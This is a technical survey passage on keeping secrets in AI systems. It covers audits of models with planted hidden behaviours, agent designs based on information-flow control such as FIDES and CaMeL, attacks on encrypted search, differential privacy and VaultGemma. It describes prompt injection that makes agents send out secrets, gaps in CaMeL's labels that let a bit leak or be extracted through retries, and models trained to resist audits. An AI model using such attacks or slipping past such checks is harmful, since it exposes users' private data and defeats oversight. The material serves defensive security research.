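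Text-based methods still did best in a broader test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent identified the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time through ordinary conversation, and between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent of the time with the three best tools, which used a helper model to produce many varied texts for the model under investigation to continue. Tools based on activations helped with some models trained on documents describing their behaviour, but made almost no difference with those trained on examples of it. For models trained on examples, stronger training against confession also removed most of the gain from the text-based tools. A failed audit may therefore show only that the developers trained the model to resist that kind of audit.

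Secrets that researchers plant may also differ from those that models acquire in practice. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to avoid or misrepresent politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They asked 90 questions and compared the answers with facts from an uncensored model. Several methods, including text completion and further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, increased the number of true statements, but none eliminated the false ones. The censored models also sometimes answered correctly without any special method. A model that had never learned about the protests could not reliably give correct answers about them, so an observer who asks often enough can tell that the knowledge is still in the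 weights.

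## Agents kept away from the secret, and systems that declare what they leak

A model that never receives a secret is its own simulator, so it doesn't leak the secret whatever a user asks. Many jobs can be done without showing the model the secret. An AI agent that forwards a contract or pays a bill has to move confidential data, but it doesn't always have to read it.

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) compares deleting a secret with telling a model to disregard it. The researchers gave two small open models documents from two customers. The second customer's document contained a made-up code and a request to disclose it, but the user asked only about the first customer. Each defence was tested in 16 trials. With no defence, the code appeared in three answers. When the researchers put markers around the documents and labelled everything between them as data, it appeared in nine. When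 a program deleted the code before the model ran, it appeared in none. Sixteen trials are too few to show that markers make matters worse, and larger models may follow them better. The result for deletion is more dependable, because a model cannot copy a code it never received.

Once one agent has read a secret, any other agent that shares its context can repeat it. In *PRISM* (2026), an undefended chain of four agents leaked at least one secret in 71.2 per cent of tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) avoids this by keeping the actual text in a gateway, while the agents pass around reference numbers in its place.

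### Noninterference

Computer scientists call the corresponding property of programs noninterference. A program has this property for a given observer if changing the secret inputs changes nothing the observer can see. A payroll program that prints "high" for salaries above a certain level lacks it, even though it never prints a salary. If a program behaves randomly, for example because it calls a language model, the probability of each visible output must stay the same when the secret inputs change. This is the simulator condition with a tolerance of zero, since a run of the program on a dummy secret can serve as the simulator.

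The usual way to enforce noninterference, or something close to it, is information-flow control. The system labels each piece of data with the people who may read it and works out a label for everything derived from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent built on this principle. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. Before the agent calls a tool, such as a program that sends email, FIDES can check that every recipient may read what the agent is about to send. Another label marks data from outside sources as untrusted, because an attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page. These hidden instructions, known as prompt injection, can make an agent send out secrets the attacker could not reach directly.

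Language models are hard to fit into such a scheme because any part of a prompt may influence any part of the answer, so the answer has to carry the combined restrictions of everything in the prompt. An agent that reads one confidential file may then be unable to send anything to an outsider. Researchers call this spread of restrictions label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated systems the resulting loss of usefulness depends heavily on how the agents and tools are connected, with rank correlations of up to 0.96.

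FIDES and an earlier design, CaMeL, limit label creep by dividing the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL's planning model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A quarantined model reads emails and files but cannot call tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the tags before every tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) passes these tags from one agent to the next, so the second agent's planning model does not receive the data either.

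### Booking an appointment

In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, an agent reads three emails and creates a calendar event if one of them contains a meeting request. The same design could work for a patient who asks an agent to read a doctor's letter and book the recommended follow-up at a clinic. The planning model would see the patient's request and the names of the values below, but never their contents.

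| Step | Value | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fetches the letter | The letter | Patient, doctor |
| The quarantined model finds the latest date for the follow-up | A date | Patient, doctor |
| The agent fetches the calendar | The calendar | Patient |
| Ordinary code finds the first free time and checks it against that date | A time | Patient |
| The patient approves the release of the time | The same time | Patient, clinic |

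The time depends on both the letter and the calendar, so only someone entitled to read both, in this case the patient, may read it. If the agent tries to send the time to the clinic, the check blocks the call and the agent asks the patient for approval. Approval changes the label on the time but not the labels on the letter and the calendar. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this kind of controlled exception, which computer scientists call declassification.

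A simulator for the clinic's view would need the appointment time, but not the letter or the rest of the calendar. The time is therefore declared leakage. The clinic learns from it that the patient is free then, and may infer from an early date that the matter is urgent.

How much can leak also depends on how the system chooses the time. If the quarantined model could pick any of 32 free times, hidden instructions in the letter might make it encode $\log_2 32=5$ bits of the diagnosis in its choice. If code always takes the first free time, the letter can affect only whether that time is soon enough, and so whether a booking happens at all. FIDES can make similar distinctions automatically because its labels can record each value's type, such as a yes-or-no answer, which carries at most one bit, or free text, which has no fixed limit.

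Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, considered letting their agent, Prudentia, ask for general permission to release a piece of private data. They decided against it because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation, and relied on approval of individual calls instead. However, their experiments used a looser rule than the one in the table, which let Prudentia send private data without asking as long as no untrusted text had influenced the decision. Under that rule, the booking would go through without the patient's approval, and a mistake by the planning model could disclose something the patient wanted to keep private.

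### What the labels miss

An agent's choice of action can reveal a secret even when the data it sends does not. Suppose the planning model asks the quarantined model whether the letter concerns the heart or the skin, reads the answer and contacts the matching clinic. Anyone who sees which clinic it contacts learns something about the diagnosis, even if the agent sends none of the letter's text. Costa and colleagues prove only explicit secrecy, which is weaker than full noninterference. It covers the data that a given sequence of actions sends out but not the choice of sequence. They considered full noninterference too restrictive because an agent that had read anything secret could then do almost nothing that outsiders could see.

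*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two gaps of this kind in CaMeL. One depends on a branch that a program does not take. Suppose a program sets two variables, `tmp` and `rich`, to true. If a secret bank balance is high, the program sets `tmp` to false. If `tmp` is still true, it sets `rich` to false. It then sends an email if `rich` is true, so the email goes out exactly when the balance is high. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when a step that depends on the secret changes it. When the balance is high, the program skips the step that would change `rich`, so `rich` still counts as public and the email passes the check.

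This leaks one bit. The other gap is that CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop that its labels do not cover. Whether a check blocks a program can depend on the secret, so an attacker can use repeated attempts to extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents in which every operation updates the labels. They proved, with a proof that a computer has checked, that every program in the language satisfies a form of noninterference. Their theorem still allows a secret to affect whether a run finishes. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the distributions of what an observer sees from finished runs with two different secrets, and let $d_\mu$ and $d_\nu$ be the probabilities that a run does not finish, perhaps because a check stopped it. Then

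$$\frac12\sum_q|\mu(q)-\nu(q)|\le\frac{d_\mu+d_\nu}{2}.$$

If runs fail to finish 2 per cent of the time with one secret and 6 per cent with the other, the left-hand side is at most 0.04. If every run finishes, the left-hand side is zero and the observer learns nothing.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging systems. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

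| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

In return, the checks stopped every attack. Without them, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. FIDES did worst in travel, where the checks rarely hindered the ordinary agent and GPT-4o struggled to work with hidden values. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41 to 68 per cent, so better models should recover some of the lost performance.

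Other designs show similar losses. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) had a model write a complete plan before any tool ran. Turning on their checks reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's checks halved the number of banking tasks completed. Their own agent, with its checks always on, did about as well as CaMeL without checks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

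Most of these losses come from stopping prompt injection rather than from keeping secrets. FIDES hid values from the planning model only when they were untrusted, and Girrens and Wang attribute their losses mainly to the rule against using untrusted data in sensitive actions. An agent that handles confidential but trustworthy files might lose much less.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons are unfair to the checks, because companies that deploy agents without them often require a person to approve every consequential action. In their tests with o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3 per cent of tasks without any human approval. FIDES completed 50.1 per cent, and Prudentia, which plans around the rules, completed 59.1 per cent. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, FIDES completed slightly more tasks than Prudentia, 75.7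 against 73.2 per cent, but needed 36.8 approvals, compared with Prudentia's 19.2. Fewer requests may also improve security, since people who see too many tend to approve them without reading.

### When the task needs the secret

No arrangement of labels can keep the appointment time from the clinic, so the definition has to allow for it. Let $L(s)$ stand for the declared leakage. The condition becomes

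$$\left|\Pr[D(V_A(s,k,z))=1]-\Pr[D(S_A(k,L(s),z))=1]\right|\le\varepsilon .$$

Alpay and Alpay define security for agents similarly, by comparing the real agent with an ideal one that receives only the permitted leakage. Their experiments test a narrow case of the definition, whether an exact code appears in the output.

Someone still has to choose $L$. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) derives it from a reference plan for the task. A leak counts against the agent only if the plan, run with the same secrets, would not have caused it. In one example, the plan reads an account number and an email, writes a summary, and sends nothing outside. An injected instruction makes the agent request a web address containing the account number. The plan never makes such a request, so the leak counts against the agent. If the plan itself sent the number to the wrong person, this definition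 would not count it as a leak.

Some declared leakage is fairly harmless. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, the server learns the length of the prompt and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) to generate. These public values, along with the model's dimensions and the data layout, fix the sequence of operations in advance, so the sequence does not depend on the prompt's content. Encrypted decoding is slow. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, takes 4,630 seconds to process the prompt on a modern processor, then 544 seconds for each token it generates.

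### The warning from encrypted search

Encrypted search shows that declared leakage can give away what a system was supposed to hide. Suppose a company stores encrypted emails on someone else's server and wants to find those that contain a certain word without revealing the word. In many designs, the company sends a scrambled version of the word, which the server uses to find the matching emails without decrypting them. Hiding which emails match would make searches much slower, so the security definition gives the simulator the list of matching emails for each query and facts such as which queries repeat. Cryptographers have proved that several schemes reveal nothing beyond this leakage.

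In *Access Pattern Disclosure on Searchable Encryption*, Islam, Kuzu and Kantarcioglu (2012) worked out the words from those lists. Their attacker counts how many emails each pair of queries has in common and compares the counts with a table of how often pairs of words occur together. An optimisation algorithm then looks for the assignment of words to queries that best fits the table. In a test on about 30,000 emails from the energy company Enron, the attack identified about 80 per cent of 150 queries, given the words for 15 per cent of them.

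Cash and colleagues (2015), in *Leakage-Abuse Attacks Against Searchable Encryption*, found a simpler and faster method for an attacker who knows the emails. Suppose "insulin" occurs in 212 of a clinic's letters, and "asthma" and "eczema" each occur in 87. If no other word occurs in exactly 212 letters, a query with 212 matches must be "insulin". A query with 87 matches could be "asthma" or "eczema". But if nine letters mention both asthma and insulin, and only three mention both eczema and insulin, the attacker can tell which it is by counting how many of the 87 letters also matched the "insulin" query. Each word identified helps to identify more. Of the 500 most common words in the Enron emails, 63 per cent had a unique count. With a full copy of the emails, the attack recovered nearly all the queries.

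Cash and colleagues found that the 2012 attack works only when the attacker already knows almost all the emails, and that their own attack also weakens when the attacker knows fewer of them. An attacker with a full copy doesn't need to decrypt the emails, but still learns what the company is searching for, which might reveal an internal investigation or a planned purchase.

Neither attack contradicts the security proofs, because both use only the declared leakage and side information and would work almost as well on the simulator's output. The proofs don't show how much an observer can infer from $L(s)$. Designers have to test that by trying to recover the secret from the leakage, using the side information a real attacker might have.

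A designer can sometimes remove the leakage by having the system do more computation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) presents a system that answers questions about private documents. For each question, a model reads every record in the database in turn and takes notes on the relevant ones, so the records it reads are the same whatever the question.

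### Checking a conclusion without seeing the records

An AI system may also have to convince someone that its conclusion is right without disclosing the data behind it. Chiesa and colleagues give the example of a system that drafts an assessment of an employee's fitness for work from medical records. The employer needs to know whether the employee is fit to work at heights but should not see the records. In a zero-knowledge proof, the system would be the prover and the employer the verifier. But the conclusion rests on a physician's judgement, which nobody can reduce to a calculation, so Chiesa and colleagues treat the physician as an oracle, an outside source that answers questions but whose workings neither side can inspect.

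Their proof that such checks cannot all be zero-knowledge holds even if the verifier may run for far longer than the original computation took. It uses an artificial oracle whose answers are random bits, fixed in advance. These answers form a table with $2^m$ rows and $m$ columns. Each row stands for a possible secret, and each entry is the oracle's answer to one question about that secret. The prover claims to know a row that contains only zeros. Any given row is all zeros with probability $2^{-m}$, so finding one by querying the oracle is infeasible when $m$ is large. The verifier has to name a row to ask about it.

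Now suppose the table has no such row, which happens with probability $(1-2^{-m})^{2^m}$, or about 37 per cent. A cheating prover picks a row at random, pretends it is all zeros and otherwise follows the honest prover's instructions. The verifier receives the messages an honest prover would send if that row were all zeros. Only the answers in that row can expose the cheat, so a reliable verifier has to ask about it. But then an honest prover's messages must also enable the verifier to find the row, which is the secret.

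The theorem puts a number on this conflict. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the verifier rejects a true claim, $\beta$ the chance that it accepts a false one, and $w$ the chance that it ends up with a valid secret. For large $m$, and with suitable limits on the computing time of both sides,

$$\alpha+\beta+w>0.36 .$$

If the verifier makes each kind of mistake at most 1 per cent of the time, it obtains a valid secret more than 34 per cent of the time. This rules out even a weaker goal than zero knowledge, in which the verifier may learn part of the secret but not recover the whole. However, a physician's answers are not random bits, and similar records usually lead to similar judgements. The fitness check may therefore still be possible, but a method for it would have to exploit some special feature of medical judgements.

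Chiesa and colleagues also considered debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems in which a second system challenges the first one's claims before a judge. If both systems know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only the honest prover knows it, the opponent and the judge together can act as the verifier in the argument above, so the same impossibility applies.

The physician can get round the theorem by signing each answer with a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can produce. The employer then doesn't need to question the physician to know that the answers are genuine. The AI system gives the employer a zero-knowledge proof that it holds records and validly signed answers that support the conclusion. It doesn't send the signed questions and answers themselves, because the questions might reveal the records. Standard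 methods can produce this proof because checking signatures is an ordinary computation. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this approach works for every computation that relies on an oracle, given a standard cryptographic assumption.

Signatures require trust in the signer. The physician sees the questions, and so may see much of the records. The physician must also sign only genuine judgements and keep the key safe. If the outside source is a program, secure hardware can do the signing. Duddu and He use processors that sign a fingerprint of the code they are running, together with a fresh random number that prevents anyone from reusing an old signature. Users then have to trust the manufacturer, and the guarantee doesn't cover attacks based on signals such as timing.

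The conclusion is itself declared leakage. An employer who learns that a roofer is unfit to work at heights may suspect epilepsy or a balance problem, and a zero-knowledge proof does not prevent that inference.

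## One person's record in the training data

Inferences like the employer's about the roofer are harder to rule out when a model learns from many people's records, because training is meant to produce knowledge that applies to people in general. A developer who trains a model on hospital notes wants it to learn which symptoms go together, but not what any one patient's notes contain. Statisticians faced the same problem with published statistics decades before language models existed.

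### Dalenius's goal

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they could not have learned without it. In a simulator-based definition of this goal, the simulator has the observer's side information but none of the data.

An example in *Coupled-Worlds Privacy* (Bassily, Groce and colleagues, 2013) shows that Dalenius's goal is too strict. Suppose a study finds a link between smoking and cancer. An insurer who knows that Anna smokes learns from the study that she is more likely to get cancer. Under Dalenius's goal, this is a breach of Anna's privacy even if she took no part in the study. The researchers could avoid the breach only by withholding their main finding.

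In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Dwork proved that every useful release of data has this problem. In her example, a person's exact height is a secret, and an observer already knows that the broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If a database reveals that average, the observer can work out Gross's exact height.

The side information in this example is the difference between a secret and a fact that the database exists to publish. Dwork's proof constructs something similar for other secrets. Let $y$ be the secret, written as a string of bits, and let $w$ be a set of answers that users can learn from the release but could not have predicted. Someone who knows the whole database applies a public recipe $s$ to $w$ and gets a string $r$, as long as $y$, that looks random to anyone who does not know $w$. They then give the observer

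$$z=(s,\;y\oplus r),$$

where $\oplus$ means flipping each bit of $y$ wherever $r$ has a 1. Without the release, $r$ might as well be a series of coin tosses, so $z$ reveals nothing about $y$. With the release, the observer can work out $w$, then $r$, and then undo the flips to recover $y$. Adding noise to the release does not solve the problem, because a more elaborate recipe produces the same $r$ even from slightly wrong answers.

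Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, concede that such an observer is somewhat contrived, but conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Encryption avoids this obstacle because only the intended reader has a key. A database has no key to separate its users from its attackers, who may be the same people.

### A simulator that lacks one record

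Dwork therefore proposed a relative goal, differential privacy, which requires any outcome to be almost as likely whether or not a particular person's record is in the data. The simulator now gets every record except that one. For a language model, the simulator is the same training run without the record, which is also the usual standard for deleting a record on request. Anna's insurer could learn about smoking from a model trained with or without her record, so the definition permits that inference.

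Let $M$ be the training procedure, $D$ the training data and $D_{-i}$ the same data without record $i$. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every $D$, every $i$ and every set $W$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in W]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_{-i})\in W]+\delta ,$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D_{-i}$ exchanged.

Here $\varepsilon$ limits a ratio of probabilities, whereas the tolerance in earlier sections limited a difference. If $\delta=0$ and $\varepsilon=1$, no outcome is more than $e\approx 2.7$ times as likely with the record as without it. An observer who starts with even odds on whether the record was in the data can then guess correctly at most 73 per cent of the time, or $e/(1+e)$. The limit is 52.5 per cent for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 88 per cent for $\varepsilon=2$. These limits apply even to an observer who knows every other record.

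*Towards Privacy for Social Networks* (Gehrke, Lui and Pass, 2011) illustrates why the definition uses a ratio. Suppose a program publishes one record chosen at random from a million. Removing Anna's record changes the probabilities by only one in a million, yet the program exposes someone's full record every time it runs. A limit on the ratio forbids this, because Anna's record can appear only if it is in the data. The additive term $\delta$ weakens that protection, so it should normally be much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

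The differential privacy guarantee covers the weights, and everything the model later writes depends on the training data only through the weights. An observer can therefore download the model and question it for years without exceeding the limit. A secret in a prompt can leak further with each answer, whereas leakage under differential privacy accumulates when the developer uses the record again, in another training step or another model.

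### Training with noise

The standard way to train a model with this guarantee is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). Ordinary training repeatedly shows the model a batch of examples and adjusts its weights so that it predicts them better. DP-SGD changes each step as follows.

1. The program draws a batch at random, giving each example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. For each example separately, it calculates the gradient $g_i$, a list of numbers showing how the prediction error would change with each weight.
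3. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit $C$, so that no example can have more than a set amount of influence.
4. It adds up the gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma C$.
5. It divides the result by the batch size $B$ and moves the weights a small distance, set by $\eta$, in the direction that reduces the error.

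Writing $\theta$ for the weights, the whole step is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right).$$

A separate calculation adds up the possible leakage over all the steps to give $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with a billion parameters, which was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee has $\varepsilon\le 2$ and $\delta\le 1.1\times10^{-10}$. The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may hold several short documents or part of a long one.

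The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences. Google trained the model for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each, so a given sequence was used in about four steps. The sequence could add at most $C$ to the total in each of those steps, and the noise on each weight had a standard deviation of $0.614\,C$. That is too little noise to hide the sequence from someone who knows which steps used it, so much of the protection comes from choosing the batches at random.

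A pattern that many sequences share can survive the noise, because their gradients add up. If all 518,000 gradients in the batch pointed the same way, their sum would have a length of $518{,}000\,C$. The noise is added to a billion weights, so its length is about $0.614\sqrt{10^9}\,C\approx 19{,}400\,C$. A batch of 10,000 sequences could contribute at most $10{,}000\,C$, which is less than the noise. Private training therefore needs very large batches, which make it expensive.

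VaultGemma's $\delta$ is slightly larger than one divided by the number of sequences. A $\delta$ that large would not, on its own, rule out a program that published one random sequence. DP-SGD does not fail this way, because its $\delta$ mostly covers rare cases where the leakage slightly exceeds the limit set by $\varepsilon$.

### Hiding one record and learning from many

Villa and colleagues argue that this kind of confidentiality conflicts with usefulness. Their proof concerns a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs from $n$ labelled pictures. An attacker who knows everything except one label can guess it correctly from the trained model with probability at most $\tfrac12+a$. Swapping one label therefore changes the probability of any given answer to a new picture by at most $2a$. Swapping all $n$ labels one at a time, until every cat is called a dog and every dog a cat, changes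 it by at most $2na$.

Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier is right when it learns from the correct labels. If it treats the two names alike, then after all the swaps it gives the originally correct answer with probability only $1-p$. The difference between $p$ and $1-p$ cannot exceed $2na$, so

$$p\le\tfrac12+na .$$

This inequality is correct, but its implications depend on the size of $a$. Villa and colleagues assume that $a$ is negligible, as cryptographers usually require, so $na$ is negligible too and the classifier is hardly better than a coin toss. Differential privacy allows a larger $a$, up to 0.23 at $\varepsilon=1$, and with three or more pictures the inequality then does not rule out perfect accuracy.

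A program can hide each label and still learn from all of them, as a simple classifier shows. Suppose the program can already sort pictures into two kinds and only needs to learn which kind people call cats. It counts how many of 1,000 labels support one answer, adds random noise to the count and chooses the answer with the majority in the noisy count. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Because changing one label changes the count by 1, noise with scale $1/\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon$-differential privacy. If all the labels agree, the program chooses wrongly with probability $\tfrac12e^{-500\varepsilon}$. The table gives the results as percentages.

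| $\varepsilon$ | Attacker's success in guessing one label, at most | Classifier's accuracy | Highest accuracy the inequality permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1 | Almost 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 50.25 | 99.7 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 50.025 | 69.7 | 75.0 |

At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the attacker does barely better than chance on any one label, while the classifier is nearly always right. The classifier's accuracy drops sharply only when $\varepsilon$ is about as small as one divided by the number of records. Hiding one record therefore does not prevent a model from learning what many records have in common.

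A stronger objection from Villa and colleagues is that differential privacy treats all the training data as confidential, although most of it needs no protection. A differentially private model also cannot reliably learn a harmless fact that appears in only one record. They suggest removing confidential data before training, filtering it from the answers, or letting only authorised users see the outputs of a model trained on it. To remove or filter the data, somebody must first identify it, which differential privacy does not require.

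### The loss of knowledge

VaultGemma shows how much performance a real model can lose when it is trained privately. Sinha and colleagues compared it with Gemma 3, a non-private Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
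| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

In Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) describe it as comparable in usefulness to non-private models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also benefited from newer training methods. Google Research has since published software for private training at scale, but it announced no successor to VaultGemma in its posts up to July 2026.

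The largest loss in the table is in general knowledge, the test that depends most on facts that few texts contain. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real Wikipedia articles supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5 per cent and Gemma 3 scored 50.4, while GPT-2 scored 39.1 even though its training ended before any of those articles existed. On topics in AI, VaultGemma scored 43.2 per cent and Gemma 3 scored 51.9. A version of Gemma 2 with the same mix of training data as VaultGemma, but twice as many parameters, scored about 50 per cent on both sets of topics.

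A language model did this scoring, and its judgements did not always match people's. But in a related test, human annotators also found more unsupported claims in articles from a privately trained model. That test used GPT-J, an older open model, which Ramesh and colleagues trained further on new Wikipedia articles. On the AI topics, ordinary training raised GPT-J's score from 32.9 to 37.7 per cent. With private training, the score was 33.8 per cent at $\varepsilon=16$ and 31.6 per cent at $\varepsilon=8$.

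The privately trained models left out some facts and made up others. They probably made things up because the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, some of which lead to false statements. Differential privacy does not protect a person from these false statements, since a model trained without their record could make the same ones.

Ramesh and colleagues also tested how often a fact must occur for a private model to learn it. They trained GPT-2 on made-up facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, in 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that occurred once per pass. With $\varepsilon=30$, a fact had to occur 60 times per pass. With $\varepsilon$ at 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those it was trained on 900 times. The experiment used a small model and only five facts at each frequency. VaultGemma, which was trained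 on far more data in much larger batches, learned some facts with $\varepsilon\le 2$.

### Extracting text from the weights

In return for these losses, private training prevents a model from memorising individual records. Sinha and colleagues tested this with about a million samples of training text. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a sample and counted the text as memorised if the model's continuation differed from the next 50 tokens by no more than 10 per cent.

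Every Gemma model trained without the guarantee reproduced a detectable share of the samples, although newer versions reproduced less. VaultGemma reproduced none, despite using the older training methods of Gemma 2. The samples came from the training data as a whole, so the test does not measure how much personal information an attacker could get. But a model that can complete a web page from its opening can do the same for a page that contains someone's address. According to Ramesh and colleagues, models trained on sensitive information may repeat it even when nobody tries to extract it.

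An attacker may not need the text of a record. Just finding out whether somebody is in a dataset, which *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* calls "tracing", is damaging if the dataset comes from an abortion clinic. A model could pass the memorisation test and still be open to tracing. VaultGemma's guarantee limits tracing too, but only loosely. At $\varepsilon=2$, an observer who knows every other training sequence and starts with even odds on whether the remaining one was included might be right up to 88 per cent of the time. A real attacker knows much less and would probably do far worse.

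### Facts that appear in several records

Differential privacy protects one record at a time, so its protection weakens when several records contain the same fact. Suppose ten documents mention Anna's diagnosis and $\varepsilon=1$. Removing one of them changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e$. Removing all ten takes ten such steps, so the factor can be as large as

$$e^{10}\approx 22{,}000 .$$

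An observer who started with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the data contained these documents could end up with odds of 22 to 1. If only one document mentioned the diagnosis, the odds could rise to at most 2.7 to 1,000.

This affects VaultGemma because some documents appeared up to seven times in its training data, although most sources supplied each document fewer than three times. The guarantee counts every repeat as a separate record. For a short document that appears seven times, the same calculation with $\varepsilon=2$ gives a factor of $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million. Repetition also matters for copyright, because the proof in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) that differential privacy protects against copying requires deduplicated data.

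Such factors are upper limits, and the actual leakage may be much smaller. In the experiment with made-up facts, the limit for a fact that occurred 60 times per pass was enormous at $\varepsilon=13$, yet the model did not learn the fact. But a developer who relies on the guarantee cannot assume that the leakage will be smaller than the limit. Sinha and McKenna expect VaultGemma to have learned almost nothing about a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but to be able to supply one that occurs in many.

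They recommend protecting all of a user's data as one record when the developer knows which data belongs to which user. This could work for messages sent through an app, but it is less suitable for web text, where friends, employers and newspapers may all have written about Anna.

### Simulators that know less

Gehrke and colleagues consider differential privacy too weak for social networks, because people resemble their friends. If the simulator has the records of all Anna's friends, it may already be able to predict what is in hers. If so, differential privacy lets the real system reveal that information too.

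In their alternative, zero-knowledge privacy, the simulator gets only what it could compute from $k$ records drawn at random, with Anna's own record blanked out. Let $A(z,M(D))$ be the conclusion that an observer with side information $z$ reaches from the release, and let $T$ be the computation on the sample. For every observer $A$ there must be a simulator $S$ such that, for every database of $n$ records, every target $i$, every $z$ and every set $W$ of conclusions,

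$$e^{-\varepsilon}\le\frac{\Pr[A(z,M(D))\in W]}{\Pr[S(z,T(D_{-i}),i,n)\in W]}\le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

If $k=0$, the simulator gets no data and the definition is close to Dalenius's goal. If $k=n$, the definition amounts to differential privacy, except that $\varepsilon$ may differ by a factor of two.

Gehrke and colleagues show the difference with a network of groups of 200 friends. In each group, at least 80 per cent of members support the same party. A program adds Laplace noise to the share of Democrats in each group and publishes the result. One person can change a group's share by at most $1/200$, so noise with a scale of 0.05 is enough for differential privacy with $\varepsilon=0.1$. If the true share is 80 per cent, the published figure falls below half about once in 800 times. Anyone who knows which group Anna belongs to can therefore guess her party correctly about 80 per cent of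 the time.

Zero-knowledge privacy forbids this release if the simulator's sample is small enough. Suppose the network has a million people in 5,000 groups and the simulator is given a random sample of 1,000 people. The sample includes nobody from roughly 82 per cent of the groups, so the simulator cannot reproduce those groups' figures. The definition still permits releasing overall averages. A program could sample 1,000 people at random and publish their average with a little noise added. For a yes-or-no question, the result would typically be wrong by less than two percentage points.

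Repeated facts also weaken the guarantee less under a version of the definition that allows a small $\delta$. A sample of 1,000 from a million records has at most a 1 per cent chance of including any of ten particular records. Protecting ten records instead of one leaves $\varepsilon$ unchanged and adds about 0.024 to $\delta$ when $\varepsilon=1$. Under differential privacy, the same change raises the permitted factor from $e$ to $e^{10}$.

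However, zero-knowledge privacy can be stricter than necessary. Gehrke and colleagues acknowledge that it would forbid releasing the party figures even with enough noise added to protect a whole group of 200. If a developer applied it to a language model, users could learn from the model only what they could learn from a small random sample of its training data. The model would lose most specialised knowledge, including facts found in thousands of documents.

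Coupled-worlds privacy lets the designer choose what to remove from the simulator's data. A function $\mathrm{priv}$ picks out the information to protect, and a function $\mathrm{alt}$ produces the reduced data that the simulator receives. The data $X$ and side information $Z$ are random, drawn from any of a stated set of distributions that represent what the observer might believe. The definition requires a simulator such that, for each possible value $v$ of the protected information and $z$ of the side information,

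$$M(X)\approx_{\varepsilon,\delta}\mathrm{Sim}(\mathrm{alt}(X))\quad\text{given }\mathrm{priv}(X)=v,\;Z=z .$$

The symbol $\approx_{\varepsilon,\delta}$ stands for the same kind of closeness as in differential privacy.

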